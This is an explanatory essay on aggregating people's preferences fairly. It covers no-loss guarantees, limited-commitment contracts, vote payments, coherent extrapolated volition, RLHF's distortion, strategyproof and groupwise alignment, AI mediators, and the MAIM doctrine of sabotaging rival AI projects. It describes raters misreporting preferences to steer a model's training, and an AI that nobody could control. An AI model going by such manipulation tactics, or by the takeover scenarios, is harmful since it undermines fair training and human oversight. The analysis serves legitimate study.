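An insecure ruler adopts the technology because citizens would otherwise look for someone who will. A very secure ruler has nothing to fear from it. Rulers in between block it because they are safe now but might not be once it is adopted. The citizens would pay such a ruler to accept the change, but most of the payment would be due after the ruler had lost power, when they would have little reason to keep their promise.

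Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain Russia's late industrialization. The tsar and the political elite at first opposed industry and even railways. They changed their minds after defeat in the Crimean War showed that falling behind was also dangerous. Industrialization then brought unrest to the cities, and revolution came in 1905, as the elite had feared. In Britain, the landed aristocracy supported industrialization even though it reduced the value of their land, because they expected to stay in power.

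The comparison with Britain is the best evidence that power mattered more than income, but comparing a few countries can't rule out other explanations. The model also assumes that a new technology can weaken the ruler. Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons why it might, such as making the ruler's rivals richer, but without this assumption no ruler in the model would block a new technology.

### Raising the weight of someone who would leave

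A guarantee lasts only if it keeps people from leaving even when their alternatives improve. Suppose Rosa and Sam run a workshop that needs both of them and earns £100,000 a year for two years. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their own income, so a weighted-sum rule divides the money in proportion to their weights. With equal weights, each gets £50,000 a year.

Before the first year, Sam is offered a job that pays 90 in the first year and 40 in the second. Rosa could earn 30 a year on her own. Sam has logarithmic utility, so he compares the products of the two years' incomes. The product is 90 × 40 = 3,600 for the job and 50 × 50 = 2,500 for the workshop, so he will leave unless Rosa gives him more.

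| | Sam, year 1 | Sam, year 2 | Rosa, year 1 | Rosa, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, if Sam stayed | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Sam leaves | 90 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Extra pay in year 1 only | 72 | 50 | 28 | 50 |
| Higher weight in both years | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

In both of the last two rows, Sam is just willing to stay. Rosa prefers the last, since 40 × 40 is more than 28 × 50. The best way for her to keep Sam is therefore to raise his weight from 1 to 1.5 and leave it there. She loses 10 a year but is still better off than she would be alone. If she could earn 45 a year elsewhere, no weights would keep them both, because together they would need more than 100 a year.

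Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, give a general method for such problems. Each person starts with a weight, and the rule adds to it whenever that person would otherwise leave. In year *t*, person *i*'s weight is

*wᵢ* + *μᵢ*₁ + *μᵢ*₂ + … + *μᵢₜ*,

where each *μ* is the increase needed in that year, or zero if the person would stay anyway. For Sam, this is 1 + 0.5 in the first year and 1 + 0.5 + 0 in the second. Cole and Kubler (2011), in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, describe the added weight as a way of capturing promises that the rule made earlier to keep people in.

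The rule has to keep those promises even after they are no longer needed. In the second year, Sam's job would pay only 40, so he would stay for an equal share. A rule that started afresh each year would go back to 50 each. If Sam expected that, the offer of 60 in the first year wouldn't be enough, since 60 × 50 is only 3,000. Rosa would have to pay him 72 in the first year instead.

Sam also has a reason to collect job offers he doesn't intend to accept. Like A's explosives, the offers improve his terms without being used, but they don't make Rosa's alternatives worse.

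When people share risk over many years, the person who wants to leave is often the one having a good year. In an example from *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993), each year one of two people, picked at random with equal chances, receives 1 and the other receives nothing. Their utility is the square root of what they consume, and each year counts half as much as the one before. Sharing equally for ever is worth 1.41 to each, but someone who has just received 1 can get 1.5 by keeping it and never sharing again.

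They therefore can't sustain equal sharing, but they can still share in part. The lucky person will give up at most 0.36 and keep 0.64, the same split a weighted-sum rule would choose if it gave that person a third more weight. The unlucky person then gets 0.36 instead of 0.5. They could share equally if both were patient enough to value next year at 59 percent or more of this year. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, proves more generally that sufficiently patient people will share risk fully in the long run, while less patient people never will.

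Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, tested a model of this kind on data from three Indian villages. In their model, the households' relative weights stay the same until a household would otherwise leave, and then change just enough to make that household indifferent between staying and leaving. The model fully explained how a household's consumption responded to its income, which the assumption of full sharing could not. It was less accurate about how consumption was divided between households, because richer households consumed less than it predicted.

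People who aren't yet part of the arrangement can also bear the burden. In *Intergenerational Insurance* (2024), young people support the old and expect the next generation to support them in turn. If the young would otherwise refuse, they have to be promised more in old age, which today's children will have to provide.

### Paying for votes

Voters can also arrange compensation among themselves before a decision. In *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, Kavner (2026) studies a model in which people first sign contracts that promise a payment if a particular option wins, and then vote. Kavner concentrates on a consensus rule, under which an option wins only if everyone ranks it first. Otherwise, the group gets a default option.

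One example has five voters and two options:

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Alternative | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Payment if the alternative wins | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Alternative after payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Voter 5 compensates the three losers exactly and keeps the whole gain of 4. The second voter, who was indifferent, gets nothing.

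Kavner calls an arrangement stable if no group can change its members' votes and payments so that at least one of them is better off and none is worse off. Under consensus, a stable arrangement that everyone is willing to join always exists, and it always selects an option with the largest total. Such an arrangement must meet three conditions. Everyone who takes part must do at least as well as they would if people voted honestly without contracts. After payments, nobody may prefer another option to the winner. Nobody may receive more than is needed to secure their support if those who pay could take the excess back.

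Kavner gives a procedure for finding such payments. It starts at the default and moves through the better options in order of their totals. At each step, the people who gain compensate anyone who would otherwise fall below the level that person had already reached. If Rosa, Sam and Tom apply it to their reforms, Tom reaches 11 at the shared reform. Rosa then has to pay him 6 to accept the lopsided one, which leaves Rosa with 24, Sam with 12 and Tom with 11. Tom gains 1 over the baseline, unlike the losers in the five-voter example, because there was another option he liked better than the default.

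The result doesn't require honesty to be everyone's best choice, so it doesn't contradict Green and Laffont's impossibility theorem. It assumes that people's utilities are known and that someone enforces the contracts. If Rosa could refuse to pay once the reform was in place, Tom would again have a reason to veto it.

Under other voting rules, such payments may not lead to a stable result. With a majority vote, Rosa would need only Sam's support for the lopsided reform. Tom could offer Sam up to 6 to vote for the shared reform instead. Rosa might then have to outbid him, and Sam would get the money.

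Kavner also points out that people may refuse a deal they would gain from. Suppose one option gives two people 1 and 1,000, another gives them 2 and 100, and both get 0 if they disagree. The first person may refuse to take part unless both choose the second option. If the other person believes this threat, the first gains 1 and the total falls by 899.

### Should the guarantee cover only those who can block?

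The commenter in the 2013 discussion considered limiting the guarantee to people who can stop the rule, which would reduce the compensation needed. If Tom has no veto, the others can adopt the lopsided reform without paying him, which leaves Rosa with 30 and Tom with 5. But this gives Tom a reason to seek a veto. If he could get one by spending 4 on lawyers or sabotage, he would end up with 11 − 4 = 7 instead of 5. Rosa would pay up to 6 to keep him from getting it. A guarantee for everyone would give Tom the same 11 without either of them wasting resources on this struggle.

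How much people gain from the power to block a deal depends on how the rule accounts for it. Ray and Vohra (2024) propose a bargaining solution in which what a group could get on its own serves only as a constraint. Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tom divide 12 equally, and Rosa and Sam find they could get 3 each without Tom. They already have 4 each, so nothing changes. If the baseline instead included what each person could get alone, any increase in that amount would bring that person a larger share. Treating threats as constraints therefore removes the incentive to make small threats, but not large ones.

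It also matters whether people can leave together. Bold points out in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that models of risk sharing usually allow a whole village to coordinate but not a smaller group that wants to break away. Tom may be unable to threaten anyone alone but able to form a rival arrangement with three other people. A rule that protects only people who can block on their own would not protect this group.

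People who can't block a decision may lose when a rule protects those who can. Suppose three people with equal weights of 1 share 150, so that each gets 50. If one of them receives an outside offer and the rule raises that person's weight to 1.5, the other two fall to about 43 each. A person who could never leave will never get such an increase, however often the others do. After 1833, enslaved people's unpaid labour went towards their owners' compensation, and the enslaved had no vote in the Parliament that decided this.

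Power can also shift after the rule is in place. If Tom has no protection now but is likely to become powerful later, he may wait and then demand a revision, and he can't credibly promise not to. Rosa then has the same reason as South to act against him while she is still stronger.

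## AI systems that combine people's preferences

The commenter in the 2013 discussion wanted a no-loss guarantee so that nobody would have a reason to shut the AI down. Since then, developers have trained chatbots on many people's ratings, and researchers have tested AI mediators that draft statements for divided groups. We can ask of all these systems, including the AI from 2013, what stops a person from losing, what baseline losses are measured against, and whether people can gain by misrepresenting what they want.

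### Coherent extrapolated volition

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more like the people they wished to be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so an AI that followed his volition would give him box B. An AI using CEV would therefore combine predictions of what people would want, rather than what they say they want.

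When these predicted wishes conflict, the AI would consider how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down.

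These rules favour leaving things as they are, but none of them guarantees that no one's expected utility falls. They don't compare Tom's expected utility with a baseline, so enough people with strong wishes could still override his objection. Yudkowsky did not think that every effect on a person should require that person's consent. An AI that served each individual separately might turn a baby into a very clever infant that never grows into a human adult, because the baby has no wish to be brought up.

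Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that even these rules might not belong in the AI's starting design. He argued that if changing the rules requires compromise, people can hardly ever remove that requirement. The same objection applies to a built-in no-loss guarantee, which would forbid its own repeal because anyone who benefits from it would lose if it were repealed.

Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Because one person holds this veto for everyone, it protects Tom only if the judge cares what happens to him. Yudkowsky also worried that it might let people in the past veto the future. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

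Like the 2013 commenter, Yudkowsky is concerned about resistance, and one aim of his essay is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's design. But the essay doesn't propose compensating anyone. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American who was building such an AI. The American would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, but he might agree to consult what all of humanity would want if it were wiser. The programmers could accept the same advice because they expect a wiser humanity to embrace Islam.

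This agreement resembles Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of the cake. Both sides accept the design because each expects the extrapolation to favour it, and at least one of them is wrong. Yudkowsky would rather the programmers kept thinking of "Islam triumphant" than learned that everyone would end up an atheist, because then they might meddle. The design therefore removes the motive to resist only while people don't know the result.

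If such an AI could read people's wishes directly, lying to it would be pointless, but people could still change what they want. A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* pointed out that if the AI adds up utilities without fixing their scale, people have a large incentive to become "utility monsters", whose enormous utilities outweigh everyone else's. Another suggested brainwashing a group of people into utility monsters. Yudkowsky responded to such worries by imagining an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend, possibly on preventing outcomes as well as on bringing them about. Equal budgets limit how much anyone can gain this way, but they don't guarantee that no one's expected utility falls. Tom could spend his whole budget on stopping the lopsided reform and still be outbid.

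### One reward for everyone

Developers usually combine ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward, which is a single number for each answer. The developer then trains the model to give answers with high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The natural baseline is the model before this training, called the untrained model here.

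The usual way to fit the reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person who values answers *x* and *y* at *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*) chooses *x* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))).

The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more.

Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer short answers and 30 prefer long ones. Their values lie between 0 and 1, and β is 10. The untrained model gives each kind of answer half the time, and training can raise the share of either kind to at most 90 percent. The table compares a majority that cares a lot about short answers with one that cares only a little.

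| | Value of a short answer | Value of a long answer | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority cares a lot** | | | | |
| 70 users | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 30 users | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| **Majority cares a little** | | | | |
| 70 users | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 30 users | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

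Short answers win 70 percent of comparisons in the first case and 67 percent in the second, so they get the higher reward in both, and training pushes the model towards them. In both cases, the expected utility of the 30 users who want long answers falls from 0.50 to 0.10. In the second case, the average expected utility falls too.

A floor at the untrained model's level would forbid any change here, since every move towards short answers hurts the minority and every move away from them hurts the majority. A third kind of answer, with a short summary followed by the details, could help. Suppose it is worth 0.8 to everyone, and that the majority cares a lot. If the untrained model gives all three kinds equally often, each user expects 0.6. Short answers still win 62 percent of comparisons with the new kind, so RLHF still favours them. With a floor of 0.6, the model could give the new kind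 at least three quarters of the time and short answers otherwise without lowering anyone's expected utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility is lost when a developer sees only comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

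(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5 when β is 10.

Suppose 9 percent of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 91 percent value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.02. When comparing the special answer with another, the first group almost always chooses it, while the second rejects it only slightly more than half the time. It therefore wins about half of its comparisons, as every other answer does. Its average value is about five times that of any other answer, but the comparisons don't show this difference.

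Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit by choosing a maximal lottery over the permitted answers. RLHF's distortion can be at least about β, twice the limit, when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour. This constraint may prevent the model from giving a popular answer often, so that it has to choose between two others that raters seldom compared directly. The rewards for those two then depend mostly on how each did against the popular answer, and the model may pick the one with far lower average utility.

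Nash learning still doesn't protect minorities. In the example with two kinds of answer, it would also give short answers 90 percent of the time, because they win most comparisons.

### Raters who try to steer the model

The 30 users might try to get a better result by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows with a two-person example that this can work. Suppose Rosa cares only about how detailed an answer is and Sam only about how funny it is. One answer scores ½ on both. Another scores ¾ for detail and 0 for humour.

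If Rosa and Sam rate honestly, the first answer has a total value of 1 and the second ¾, so a method that maximizes the total chooses the first and each gets ½. But if Rosa rates as if she disliked humour as much as she likes detail, the first answer seems worthless to her. The method then chooses the second, which gives Rosa ¾ and Sam 0. If the untrained model gave each answer half the time, Sam's expected value would have been ¼, so Rosa's lie leaves him below that baseline.

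Maximizing the utility of whoever is worst off doesn't prevent this. If Sam cares equally about detail and humour, Rosa can still lower his utility from ½ to ⅜ with the same lie. In another example, one rater reduces the group's total utility almost to zero by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with *k* raters, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total utility in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries. For example, suppose a method follows only one of ten raters. If that rater slightly prefers an answer that the other nine consider worthless, the group may get a total utility of 1 when almost 10 was possible.

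Their remedy is to fit a separate reward for each rater and take the median weight for each feature. Suppose the weights on humour are −1, 2 and 3. The median is 2, and the third rater can't raise it by claiming a weight of 30. Because each rater provides only a limited number of comparisons, the method considers the range of weights that would fit them and trains the model against the least favourable medians. Someone may still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater provides more comparisons.

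This depends on the strong assumption that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. That assumption fails for Rosa and Sam's two answers, where more detail means less humour. Even when it holds, honesty doesn't protect raters who are outvoted. The rater with a weight of −1 gets a model that is as funny as possible, and would have been better off with the untrained model.

### A floor for each group

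A chatbot can give different users different answers. If half of its users like only short answers and half like only long ones, and each user gets a utility of 1 from an answer they like and 0 from one they don't, any fixed mixture of short and long answers gives them an average utility of ½. A chatbot with information about each user's preference can give everyone a utility of 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this to protect many groups at once, even when the groups overlap. Its method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps a separate lottery over answers for each group. A user in several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' lotteries, and each comparison updates the lottery of every group the user belongs to. The developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them.

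The guarantee compares each group's average utility with what the best single lottery for that group would give it. With enough data and β equal to 4, every group gets at least 48 percent of that benchmark. A group can still end up worse off than under the untrained model. If the best lottery would give a group 0.8 and the untrained model gives it 0.6, the guarantee ensures only 0.39. But when almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and nothing prevents the model from giving it, the group gets nearly the whole benchmark. The benchmark is never below what the untrained model gives, so such a group's average can fall only slightly.

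Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They placed these people in six overlapping groups by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. Each method received one simulated comparison per person. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the distortion for the group that did worst, where 1 means that the group did as well as under its own best lottery.

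| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained (every option equally likely) | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF, everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| GLHF, separate groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the coffee test, both methods that served everyone the same lottery raised the overall average but left several groups worse off than no training at all. The example with 100 users had the same problem, but this test used real people's tastes. With separate groups, every group did better on average than under the untrained model. In the test about the sky, training helped under every method, partly because two of the six answers were false and the untrained model gave one of those two a third of the time.

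The results are averages for groups that the researchers chose, so they don't exclude losses for individuals within a group. The theorems also take people's comparisons and group memberships as given. If a chatbot infers group membership from settings that users control, users may choose settings that get them a better mixture.

Giving different people different answers can't settle a decision that everyone has to share, such as what A and B do with the universe. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also notes that one policy for everyone may be better when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

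Other recent methods take minorities into account without guaranteeing anyone a minimum. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each answer's reward with past rewards from users with similar preferences, which keeps the majority's ratings from overriding a minority's. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) lets training make a model worse on one kind of preference if the dominant coalition of others gains enough. Its "players" are separate training objectives, but if the same rule were applied to people, someone who expected to lose could not veto a change that benefited the dominant coalition enough.

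Being able to choose among chatbots may not protect minorities. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes language models that each choose which parts of the population to align with. In a social media setting, all of the models may ignore the same groups, and the paper proposes a way to avoid this.

### Mediators that write a shared statement

AI can also help people look for agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group privately wrote their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select a statement. The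 members then criticized the statement in writing, and the mediator revised it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. When participants compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time. Groups were less divided after the process, and successful statements included dissenting views while following the majority's position. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

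None of this is evidence that no one's expected utility fell, because people can endorse a text without accepting its consequences. Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tom all endorse the statement "The village needs better buses, and everyone should pay a fair share". If the council responds with a £50 levy on each of them, Tom, who never takes the bus, loses £50. He may have endorsed the statement because it was fairer than the other drafts, or because he thought his fair share would be nothing. Nobody asked him to compare the levy with having no new buses, and he couldn't veto it. People outside the group may have to pay too.

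Participants can also manipulate the mediator. Someone who expects it to seek a middle position can state a more extreme opinion than they hold, or criticize a draft they find acceptable.

In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), two copies of a language model bargain with no people involved. They receive conflicting personas and discuss a problem until a third model judges that they have found a plan both could accept, even if minor details are still open. This may teach a model to look for compromises, but a persona can't lose anything, so its consent is weak evidence of whether a real person in that position would do better than at the baseline.

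### What a better mediator could do

A more capable AI could estimate the surplus from a decision, which would help groups use payment rules that give people a reason to report their preferences honestly. Nakamura's method needs a more precise estimate for larger groups, so an AI's estimate might be precise enough for a group deciding on a drain or a shared workshop, though not for a country.

The AI system would also need evidence that people can't fake. If it inferred Sam's losses from his messages and purchases, he would have a reason to exaggerate them by complaining to his friends about the drain and buying waterproof boots.

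Better forecasts could narrow disputes about the baseline, but only if people believe them. An AI with a good record of predicting conflicts might persuade A and B that they can't both have a 0.6 chance of winning. Its forecasts still wouldn't determine which baseline to use. The AI would also have to withhold some forecasts, such as which farmer's crop a flood will destroy, until people had signed an agreement.

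A mediator might help most with compensation. It could collect Rosa's payment to Tom before the vote on the lopsided reform and release it automatically once the reform takes effect. That would solve the commitment problem as long as Rosa couldn't seize the money or reprogram the mediator. But to hold the most powerful party to its promises, a mediator would need more power than that party, and then everyone would want to control the mediator.

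A mediator that everyone trusts could make A and B keep to the result of a coin toss, but even it couldn't compensate B for a universe filled with paperclips.

### Sabotage between states

People who expect an AI project to harm them may sabotage it rather than wait for a mediator. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. A state would have reason to fear both the project's success, which would give the rival overwhelming power, and its failure, which would release an AI that nobody could control. The state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and, if these failed, bomb the data centres.

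Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the major powers are already in this standoff, and they want to make it more stable, for example by having states build data centres far from cities.

The 2013 argument for the guarantee can be applied to states instead of individuals. A state building an AI could reduce other states' motive for sabotage by promising that they won't lose, but only if they believe the promise. Suppose a state values its present position at 10 and a world run by its rival's AI at 2. It thinks the project has a 0.9 chance of success, and it can halve that chance through sabotage that lowers its own utility by 1. Sabotage would raise its expected utility from 2.8 to 5.4. If the rival promises that the state will still get 10, the state will hold back only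 if it thinks there is at least a 72 percent chance that the rival will keep its word. The promise can be less convincing when sabotage is harder. If sabotage lowered the state's utility by 3, a chance of one in six would be enough.

Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that deterrence needs clearer and earlier red lines, because a rival may not notice the decisive stage of a project in time to stop it. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation question the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. To stop a rival's AI project, a state has to strike first, on uncertain evidence, and the rival may strike back. The project may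 also be spread over many sites.

Even if the threat works, it may not protect individuals. A state that can disable data centres can demand a share of the gains, but nothing obliges it to pass that share on to its citizens.
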